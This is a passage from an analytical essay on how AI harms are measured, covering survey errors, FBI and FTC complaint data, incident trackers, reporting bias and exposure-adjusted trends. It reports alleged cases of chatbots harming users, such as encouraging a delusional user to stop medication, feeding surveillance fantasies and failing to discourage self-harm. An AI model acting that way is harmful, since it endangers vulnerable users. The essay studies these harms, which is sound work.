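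Sippy and colleagues report that on average 15% of people said they had been exposed to harmful deepfakes. This is the average of the last three rows of the table, not the share who had encountered at least one of the three types. That share must be at least 19%, because 19% had encountered pornographic deepfakes, and could be as high as 44% if nobody had encountered more than one type. The 15% is therefore not comparable with the Ada Lovelace Institute's 67%, which is the share of people who had experienced any type.

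A deepfake often does not harm the people who encounter it. The main victim of a pornographic deepfake is the woman it depicts, and she may never see it. A survey of viewers could record thousands of encounters with one video without including her.

Reported concern varies much less with the wording of the question. Over 90% of people in both surveys said they were concerned, partly because that figure included those who were only "somewhat concerned". Answers varied more when people were asked about themselves. In the deepfake survey, 89% were concerned that deepfakes would facilitate fraud, but 61% were afraid of being a target.

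The questions about fear (61%) and encounters with deepfake fraud (9%) concern different victims, so the gap between the figures does not show that fear far exceeds experience. The first question described someone impersonating the respondent to trick friends or family, and the second described someone impersonating a person the respondent knew. To compare fear with experience, researchers would have to describe the same event in both questions, with the respondent in the same role.

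People may also worry about an AI system because of experiences that had nothing to do with AI. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* uses the World Risk Poll, an international survey. In Norway, 26% of people who had experienced discrimination thought AI would mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 14% of those who had not. The gap was only three percentage points worldwide, but at least ten in 16 countries. People whom officials have treated unfairly may have good reason to expect unfair treatment from the software officials use. But the poll did not ask respondents whether AI had harmed them, so their answers are evidence only of anticipated harm.

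### Why surveys exaggerate rare harms

Even a clearly worded question produces some wrong answers. People misread it, click carelessly, remember an event from years earlier as recent, or assume that an ordinary scammer used AI. These mistakes matter little when a harm is common, but when it is rare, false reports can outnumber the true ones.

Suppose 0.5% of adults have lost money to voice-cloning fraud, and a pollster asks 10,000 adults whether this has happened to them. 80% of the victims say yes, and the rest have forgotten, are embarrassed or never realised the voice was fake. Another 2% of the people who aren't victims say yes by mistake.

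| | People | Say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 239 |

The pollster would report that 2.4% of adults had been victims, nearly five times the true figure, and 199 of the 239 reports (about 83%) would be false. Non-victims far outnumber victims, so the 2% of them who answered incorrectly would account for most of the reports.

The same errors can hide a change. If the true share doubled to 1%, 80 victims and 198 other people would say yes, and the result would rise only from 2.4% to 2.8%. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point for a result this size, so it would probably miss the doubling. The errors matter much less for a common harm. If 30% of people were victims, only about 6% of the reports would be false, and the survey would slightly understate how common the harm is because some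 victims would say no.

A pollster who knows both error rates can work backwards:

True share = (share saying yes − false-yes rate) ÷ (share of victims saying yes − false-yes rate)

In this example, the estimate is (2.39% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 0.5%. It depends heavily on the false-yes rate. If the pollster assumes 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate more than doubles, to 1.1%, and at 2.4% there appear to be no victims. The result of a survey of a rare harm may therefore depend more on how often people answer carelessly than on how common the harm is.

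Sippy and colleagues measured the false-yes rate by showing people descriptions of six political deepfakes that had circulated in the UK and five that the researchers had made up, such as a fake video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% of people said they had seen each real deepfake, and 3.5% said they had seen each invented one. If people were equally likely to misremember seeing a real deepfake that they had not seen, more than a third of the reports about real ones were false. By subtraction, the researchers estimate that about 5.7% of people had actually seen each real one.

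This is a better figure than the original 9.1%, though it isn't exact. Some people may have confused an invented deepfake with a similar real one, and others will have forgotten what they saw. The test also measured memory of political content, and people may make more or fewer mistakes about losing money, which is usually more memorable than a clip of a politician.

Surveys can miss harms as well as exaggerate them. Only 18% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, but 59% were concerned once the researchers described it. The researchers asked about personal experience only for chatbots, because they thought people would struggle to say whether they had experienced something like an AI-supported loan decision. A survey can therefore hardly measure people's experience of hidden systems, though it can measure their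 worry about them.

### Better questions about experience

The best way to reduce false reports is to ask about an event that people can recognise, and leave the judgement about AI until later. For voice-cloning fraud, an interviewer might ask:

1. In the past 12 months, has anyone phoned you, sounded like a person you know, and asked for money?
2. How did you find out that it wasn't that person?
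3. Did you send any money, and if so how much?
4. What makes you think, or doubt, that the caller used AI?
5. Did you report the call, and to whom?

With the time limit, researchers can calculate an annual rate and compare it with other years. People will still report some older events as if they happened in the past year, so it helps to tie the period to a date they remember, such as a holiday or birthday. The description excludes ordinary scam emails without asking people to identify AI, which they may not be able to do. In the deepfake survey, only 17% were confident that they could spot a deepfake.

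The follow-up questions help separate losses from near misses and mistaken reports. Someone who sent $2,000 reports a financial loss, someone who hung up reports a near miss for theft, and someone who can't describe the call probably misunderstood the question. If these questions removed nine in ten of the false reports in the earlier example and none of the true ones, about 60 people would remain, a third of them mistaken. The survey would be much more accurate but would still slightly overstate the harm.

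Researchers could then check some of the remaining reports against records, with permission. A bank statement can confirm a payment, though not that AI produced the voice. Researchers should also follow up a sample of people who said no, because those people include the victims the first question missed. Checking records works less well for harms that leave few of them. A person may have become dependent on a chatbot without seeing a doctor, and a researcher who accepted only medical records would wrongly treat their report as false.

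### What the FBI's AI label shows

Complaint files avoid some of these errors, since hardly anyone fills in a long form by accident. They have other weaknesses, which are clearest in the FBI's figures on internet crime. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the report that appeared in April was the first to give losses from AI-related scams. The FBI gives the following figures for 2025:

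| | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses to fraudulent business emails | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Losses to romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

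The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and it involves large sums whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Outside investment fraud, the average loss was about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

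Since the FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, the label can't establish that AI was responsible for a loss. One victim may have guessed that a polished email came from a chatbot. Another may mention AI because the fraudster promised that a nonexistent AI program would trade for them, in which case AI may have played no part beyond the false promise. The FBI variously describes the scams as "involving AI" or having "a likely AI-nexus" or "a reported AI-nexus", although all these losses come from complaints with the same label.

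The total may nevertheless be too low, because victims who don't notice AI won't mention it. For example, 20 out of 1,000 fraud complaints might mention AI. If investigators found that the fraudsters had used AI in only 12 of those 20 cases, but also in 5% of the other 980, or 49, then AI would have contributed to 61 frauds. That is about three times the number of complaints that mentioned AI, even though two in five of those complaints were wrong about it. Finding many mistaken labels therefore doesn't show that the total is too high.

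Nobody knows yet what share of investment fraud losses involves AI. The FBI says the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap is equally consistent with fraudsters not using AI in most of those cases. To find out, investigators could examine the messages and recordings from a random sample of complaints, including ones that don't mention AI.

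The figures by age are ambiguous in the same way. Complainants aged 60 or over referred to AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 or younger. Fraudsters may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise it. The older group reported $352 million in AI-related losses, 39% of the total, so any failure to recognise AI in this group could leave large AI-related losses uncounted.

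The FBI data also have gaps. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, but the types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496, leaving about 40% unaccounted for. Some people may have complained more than once. And because the FBI did not use the AI label in earlier years, its figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing. If the 2026 figures are higher, part of the rise could be due to more people having learned to suspect AI.

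### Complaints about chatbots

Complaints about psychological harm are even harder to interpret. The technology news site Gizmodo asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, for a year's complaints about ChatGPT. There were 93, according to Gizmodo's article *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription or had paid a fake ChatGPT site. Others said bad advice had made a dog sick or burned someone's skin.

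Gizmodo printed eight complaints in full, and seven of them allege psychological or emotional harm. A mother in Utah said ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. A person in Virginia described going without sleep for more than 24 hours after the chatbot supplied stories of surveillance and assassination plots. The eighth came from a researcher who said ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and called for it to be taken off the market. That complaint describes a feared danger, not an experienced harm.

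Seven complaints out of 93 is a minimum, because Gizmodo chose which ones to print. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not check any of them. The harms are all alleged, and each complaint contains at least three claims: that the person suffered, that ChatGPT said what they report, and that they would have suffered less without it. Chat logs could often settle what ChatGPT said. It is much harder to establish whether ChatGPT caused or worsened an illness, since someone who is already becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more.

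A person who makes a false statement in such a complaint may still have been harmed. One complainant in North Carolina said the company behind ChatGPT had stolen their "soulprint" and ended by saying they were struggling and felt very alone. No investigator could confirm the theft, but the distress may be real, and if ChatGPT encouraged the belief, the belief is part of the harm. An official who rejected every complaint with an implausible claim would tend to exclude the people a chatbot had misled most.

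FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, obtained a larger set. Its *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with xAI, Elon Musk's company. Another complainant said that their health had deteriorated after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and that a psychiatrist had to change their medication. A count of psychological complaints would combine people who say that using a chatbot harmed them with people who say that losing one did, although regulators would need to respond to the two problems differently.

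The FTC told FedScoop that it doesn't respond to each complaint but uses them to direct investigations and warn consumers about trends. Complaints suit this purpose well, since seven similar accounts may justify demanding a company's records even if they can't be used to estimate how many people the company has harmed.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of the scale of harm, as an estimate by OpenAI shows. According to the Pulitzer Center (2026), the company disclosed in October 2025 that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users (0.07%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said that the estimate was uncertain and might change significantly. The estimate also covers the whole world, while the FTC receives complaints mainly from Americans, and it doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because some of these users would have had the same symptoms without it. Even if ChatGPT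 has made far fewer than 560,000 people ill, that could still be thousands of times the number who complained.

### How few victims complain

Research on ordinary fraud gives some idea of how many victims stay silent. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that victims complained to somebody other than family and friends, though not necessarily to an authority, in about 45% of cases. Grosz and Raval, economists at the FTC, cite Anderson's study as showing that only 5% of people affected by fraud complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies.

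People may not complain because they expect no help, because the loss is too small to justify the effort, or because they are ashamed. The FBI says shame often stops victims from reporting sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. AI now makes it possible to fake such images.

If 5% of victims complain, the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints would imply roughly 447,000 victims, but this is only a rough estimate. The 5% includes complaints to every government agency, so the share who complain to the FBI should be lower and the number of victims higher. Some of the 22,364 complaints did not involve AI, which would reduce the estimate. The surveys behind the 5% figure also predate cheap voice cloning, and nobody has established whether victims of AI-assisted fraud complain as often as other victims.

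The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has made a similar adjustment to the FBI's loss figures. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimate that the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 was over seven times what people reported to the FBI. The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion. The ratio of estimated to reported losses is almost the same for AI-related losses, cryptocurrency losses and the total, which suggests that the federation applied one multiplier to everything. If so, the $6.3 billion adds no new information about AI and magnifies any mistakes in which losses the FBI labeled as AI-related.

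A multiplier of seven for losses could be consistent with 20 victims for every complaint. People who lose a lot of money are probably more likely to complain, so complaints would cover a larger share of losses than of victims. The typical complaint is therefore likely to describe a larger loss than the typical fraud.

Complaints can still help show where a problem is worst. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, Raval compared complaints with data on actual victims in four law enforcement cases. Victims outnumbered complaints by several orders of magnitude, but areas with more victims did have higher complaint rates. The pattern was less reliable for demographic groups. Surveys have found much higher rates of fraud among Black and Hispanic Americans than in the general population, which contrasts with Raval's findings about who complains. An official who sent help only where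 complaints were most common could therefore overlook some of the people fraudsters target most.

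## Whether the record can be corrected for reporting bias and exposure

If 5% of fraud victims complain, an analyst can multiply the complaints by 20 to estimate the number of victims. For most AI harms, nobody has even a rough multiplier, and the right one may change from year to year. The analyst also has to divide the estimate by exposure to tell whether an AI system has become more dangerous or is only being used more.

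### Where harms drop out of the record

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public tracker. The table gives invented pass rates for injuries caused by self-driving cars and for loans that a credit-scoring program unfairly refuses.

| Stage | What has to happen | Car injuries | Loan refusals |
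|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 95% | 20% |
| Attribution | They recognise that AI was involved | 90% | 25% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 95% | 80% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 80% | 10% |
| Capture | The tracker picks up the report | 90% | 50% |
| Scope | The report fits the tracker's definition | 95% | 90% |
| Left from 10,000 harms | | about 5,560 | 18 |

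Each rate applies only to the harms that got through the previous stage, so the losses multiply. Car injuries and loan refusals happened equally often, and their rates differ by at most a factor of eight at any one stage, but the tracker ends up with about 300 car injuries for every loan refusal.

Self-driving cars allow a rough check for reporting bias using real data, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. The federal crash reports that Mengesha and colleagues use contain 537 crashes for 2024 alone. Most damaged property and injured nobody, so journalists had little reason to cover them.

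Companies rarely supply the missing reports themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like democratic processes or the quality of public information. A tracker had already recorded all these incidents from other sources, so the study can't show what share of all harms companies leave unreported.

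In principle, an analyst could start from the 18 entries and divide by each of the six rates to get back to 10,000 loan refusals. But if each rate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and all the errors went the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. The true number could then be anywhere from about 900 to 114,000.

### Comparing two periods instead of estimating a total

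Mengesha and colleagues ask only whether harm is growing faster or slower than exposure. They begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. For self-driving cars, they ask how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

They then estimate harm and exposure in two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

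1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a survey and a census. Trackers can supply a minimum for the harm.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines how much confidence the result deserves. The two trends together give a class:

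| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence doesn't show which way either trend is going, the question is Unclassifiable. An Escalating harm needs an urgent response. A Concentrating harm needs targeted protection, because fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm. The class doesn't depend on the amount of harm, so a Mitigating harm can be very large and still growing.

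Reported self-driving crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell by about 42%, which makes the class Mitigating. Judged by the number of crashes alone, the cars would have seemed nearly twice as dangerous.

The method fails for most deliberate harms, because attackers don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues made no judgement about AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may only reflect a change in which organisations sent Verizon their data, and no source counted the attacks that failed.

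### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare the number of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them.

A language model found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many harms each entry described. These estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reports of safety tests, and three composite narratives.

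Two of the composite narratives account for nearly all the increase. One is OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assesses chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. OpenAI's number includes people whom ChatGPT may have helped, so it can't be used as a minimum estimate of harm. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

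With so few usable entries, they estimated the number of conversations by another route:

1. They combined ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers with its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users who are American. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all chatbots throughout both years.
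3. From OpenAI's published tests, they estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied these figures for each month and added up the months.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
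| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but the harm rate fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, so the class is Mitigating. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, although its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values within those ranges and classified each draw. About 82% of the draws came out as Mitigating and 14% as Escalating. Because the draws disagreed about the direction of the harm rate, an adjustment then shifted weight to Unclassifiable. The published weights after this adjustment are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

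### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

Dividing the estimated harm by the estimated exposure just gives back the share of undesirable responses used to calculate the harm. User numbers affect the 2025 average only by giving more weight to the later, busier months. The fall in the harm rate is therefore OpenAI's own measurement of how much its models improved, applied to all other chatbots as well.

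Suppose OpenAI's figures are right for ChatGPT but no other chatbot improved. If 40% of the conversations took place on other systems, the harm rate for 2025 would be:

0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60% = 44%

The rate would still have fallen by about a quarter, though there would have been 5.3 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. It would not have fallen only if the other chatbots had responded badly every time, or if OpenAI's newer models had been no better than its old ones. We can therefore be fairly confident that the rate fell, if OpenAI's figures are even roughly accurate.

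The size of the harm is much less certain. OpenAI measured its responses on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high as well. OpenAI was also reporting on its own products and has an interest in showing progress. Outside researchers could check the direction of the change by running the same test conversations on old and new models from several companies.

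Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. By the paper's inputs, the number of users grew about sevenfold from January 2024 to December 2025, while the share of undesirable responses fell to less than a seventh of its starting level. These figures imply about 5% fewer harmful conversations in the last month than in the first, even though the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

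Most of the 4 million conversations may not have involved experienced harm. A chatbot that fails to discourage self-harm acts dangerously, but the user may be no worse off. The estimate is closer to a count of hazards and near misses, and nobody knows what fraction of them led to injury.

### Estimating what two trackers both missed

Suppose one tracker lists 200 harms of some kind, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first tracker has found 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all such harms, its 200 entries imply a total of 500:

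200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The trackers list 290 different harms between them, so about 210 are in neither. This method is called capture-recapture. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* traces it to ecologists, who tag the animals they catch and then count the tagged ones in a later catch. A version for small samples, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses, gives a total of 497 harms (95% interval 417 to 576).

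That interval allows only for chance. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four assumptions that also have to hold: the population is clearly defined, cases can be matched reliably across the two lists, the lists are independent of each other, and every case has the same probability of appearing on a given list.

Two trackers that rely on news reports violate the last two assumptions. Suppose 2,000 harms occurred and journalists covered 500 of them. If one tracker picks up 40% of the covered harms and the other independently picks up 30%, they will list 200 and 150 harms and share 60, as before, and the method will again give 500. The method estimates how many harms reached the news, and the other 1,500 do not affect the result.

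If both trackers are more likely to list big stories, the estimate will tend to fall below even 500. Suppose 100 of the 500 covered harms made headlines. The first tracker lists 80 of these and 120 of the other 400, while the second lists 70 and 80. Their totals are still 200 and 150, but they will share about 80 entries, which lowers the estimate to 375.

Epidemiologists have the same problem. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying other registers, so a case in one source is likely to be in the others. This makes estimates too low, and the review strongly recommends using at least three sources to examine the dependence between them. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work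 in Norway, cites the view that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. A third news-based tracker would not help much with AI, since all three would miss the harms that journalists never learned about.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If researchers recognised only 40 of the 60 shared entries, perhaps because the trackers described the same event under different titles, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. Entries that describe no actual harm also inflate the estimate, so researchers would have to remove hazards and composite narratives first.

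Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have matched records across three trackers, so the overlaps should be fairly easy to obtain. If the matching was good, the estimate would be a rough minimum for the kinds of harm that the press covers. Comparing a tracker with hospital records or complaint files would make the lists more independent, though a victim who complains to the authorities may also be more willing to talk to a journalist.

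### Bounds for unreported cases

An analyst who doesn't trust any assumption about unreported harms can still calculate how much those harms could change the result. Suppose fraud accounts for 60% of a tracker's entries, and the tracker misses half of all harms. Fraud's true share of all harms could then be anywhere from 30%, if none of the missing harms were fraud, to 80%, if all of them were.

| Share of harms missing from the tracker | True share that is fraud |
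|---|---|
| 20% | 48% to 68% |
| 50% | 30% to 80% |
| 90% | 6% to 96% |

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this type, and Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using them on data from AI incident databases in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They note that the bounds widen as the unreported share grows, but don't calculate any. The last row is probably the most realistic for most AI harms, and its range of 6% to 96% is of little use.

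A defensible assumption can narrow the range. If fraud is at least as likely to be recorded in the tracker as other harms are, its true share can't exceed 60%, so the range in the second row becomes 30% to 60%. Readers can judge the assumption separately from the arithmetic.

Bounds are also useful for trends. Suppose a tracker's entries rise from 100 to 150 in a year, and we know only that it records between 5% and 10% of harms each year. There were then 1,000 to 2,000 harms in the first year and 1,500 to 3,000 in the second, so the change could be anything from a 25% fall to a tripling. But if the share recorded was the same in both years, harm rose by 50%, whatever that share was.

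### When publicity raises reports without raising harm

The share of harms that people report often changes, and publicity is one of the main reasons. Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. After a safety warning or a burst of news coverage, more of them send in reports, even if the drug is harming no more people than before. Specialists call this stimulated reporting.

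Suppose a drug causes liver damage in 10,000 patients a year and doctors report 2% of the cases. After a television documentary about the drug, they report 6%. Reports rise from 200 to 600, although the number of patients harmed hasn't changed. Publicity can make the trend in reports a less reliable measure of changes in harm, even when the added reports are accurate and make the record more complete.

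Coverage of deaths linked to chatbots may have contributed to the rise in the AI Incident Database's matches from two to 12. One way to check is to sort reports by when the harm occurred instead of when it was reported. If many of the new reports describe old events, publicity probably accounts for much of the increase. Another way is to look at harms the publicity didn't concern. If complaints about a chatbot's billing errors stay level while complaints about psychological harm triple, growth in the number of users is unlikely to explain the whole increase. However, this comparison can't distinguish the effect of publicity from a real increase in psychological harm.

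Abraham and colleagues try to remove the effect of publicity statistically. For deepfakes, they measure publicity by worldwide Google searches for the word. They estimate exposure from the number of programmers who have bookmarked popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halve the weight of each bookmark every two years. Both measures are clever but weak. People may search for deepfakes because deepfakes are doing more damage, and the correction would then remove some of the growth in harm along with the effect of publicity. A bookmark also doesn't show whether anyone used the software or whom they used it against.

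Abraham and colleagues find their own statistical models, and others like them, "inadequate for risk determinations". They propose that panels of experts use the models to judge which phase a harm has reached, such as rare, rapidly expanding, or common but under control. The approach borrows from public health agencies, which had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also reintroduces personal judgement, although experts on self-driving cars can at least compare their judgements with mandatory crash reports.

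Slow reporting distorts trends in the other direction. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied took an average of 170 days to be reported, so the most recent months in a tracker tend to look safer than they were. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database's figures keep changing, including those for past years. An apparent fall in the latest year may disappear once late reports arrive.

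### Incidents compared with usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about insuring AI agents, attempts to correct for exposure across the most advanced AI systems as a whole, using a measure similar to deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Its usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double.

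Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. To test this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variations, and they attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

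They are frank about the biases in their sources:

| Source | Biases that Trout and colleagues list |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public attention adds reports, but incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine |
| Company disclosures | Companies that invest more in detection find more violations; some figures count harms prevented |
| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market and concern alleged harm, mostly in the US |
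| User numbers | They show how many people use AI, not how much, and miss most business use |
| Data processed | Newer models process far more for small gains, and Google's figures include AI in every search |
| Business spending | It omits companies' in-house models and isn't adjusted for falling prices |

They also acknowledge that the incident index mixes near misses with actual harms, that three annual figures can't establish a trend statistically, and that businesses have reasons to hide their failures.

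Leaving out one series at a time shows whether the result depends on any single source, but it can't reveal an error that most of the sources share, such as growing underreporting. Trout and colleagues suspect that this is the stronger of the two biases in the AI Incident Database. For underreporting to explain the whole decline, the share of incidents that enter the record must have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level, for example from 10% to 2%. That is a large drop in two years, but it is conceivable for minor incidents that journalists no longer find interesting.

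The size of the decline also depends heavily on which measures one compares. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio of entries to spending fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's reports and moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. Better detection at OpenAI may have masked a larger improvement. Still, the evidence that incidents grew more slowly than usage is stronger than the evidence that the incident rate fell by 80%.

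Even if incidents per use really did fall by that much, losses per use might not have fallen as far. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Their examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average loss per incident grew fivefold, losses per use would stay the same.

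### Which biases cancel in a trend

The number of harms in a record equals the number that occurred multiplied by the share recorded. The trend therefore has two parts:

change in the record = change in harm × change in the share recorded

A bias cancels if it removes the same proportion of harms in both periods. A tracker that always misses 90% of harms in languages other than English will give the right trend for those harms, but not the right total. The same applies if shame stops the same proportion of victims from complaining each year. The bias from OpenAI's use of challenging conversations would also cancel if its newer models improved by the same proportion in ordinary conversations.

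Biases that change between the periods don't cancel. Publicity, better detection, reporting delays and improvements to the trackers all alter the share of harms recorded. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. This should bring in harms that the press missed, but it will also make the count jump, so anyone comparing the years before and after will have to separate the new sources from the old ones.

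Dividing the number of incidents by another count can correct for some of these changes. *AI incidents analysis and trends* measures incidents as a share of AI-related news, which corrects for growth in coverage of AI but not for journalists becoming more interested in AI's failures in particular.

False entries distort a trend even if their number stays constant. Suppose a tracker gains 100 false entries every year, while the number of genuine entries it gains doubles from 20 to 40. The yearly total rises from 120 to 140, so a doubling of harm looks like a 17% increase. In surveys of rare harms, mistaken answers hide changes in the same way.

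A change in the mix of harms can mislead an analyst even when the share recorded stays constant for each kind. Suppose a tracker always records half of all self-driving injuries and 1% of psychological harms from chatbots:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving injuries | 100 | 50 |
| Psychological harms | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All harms | 1,100 | 3,050 |
| Entries in the tracker | 50 + 10 = 60 | 25 + 30 = 55 |

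Harm has nearly tripled, but the tracker's total has fallen. The same could happen in the records of harm to children that Jiao and colleagues studied, which probably undercount slow harms. An analyst can avoid this error by following each kind of harm separately, but then has fewer cases for judging each trend.

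## Whether past harm predicts future harm

Even with a complete and unbiased record of past harm, predicting how much harm AI will cause requires assuming that some things will stay the same. That assumption is much safer for some harms than for others.

### How past incidents become a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. To forecast self-driving crashes, for example, a forecaster would:

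1. Define the event, such as a crash that companies must report to US regulators.
2. Choose comparable cases, such as all self-driving cars on US public roads.
3. Count the crashes and the miles driven, and divide crashes by miles.
4. Multiply that rate by the miles expected next year.
5. Adjust for anything that has changed.

The 537 crashes in 2024 occurred over roughly 57 million miles, a rate of 9.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 crashes, but companies reported 1,021. A forecaster who ignored the increase in mileage and expected another 537 crashes would have predicted too few.

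A base rate is a good guide only if the system and the definition of the event stay much the same and the forecaster knows the exposure. With AI, all three conditions often fail. Trackers change their methods, nobody counts hackers' attempted attacks, and the systems can change within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panels forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR added a preview of a new Anthropic model to the benchmark, so later respondents had evidence that earlier ones lacked.

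These conditions hold better for fraud, because criminals keep wanting money even when their tools change. Losses that people reported to the FBI from internet crime of all kinds rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The table continues that trend and compares it with the median expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026:

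| Year | Trend continues | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid |
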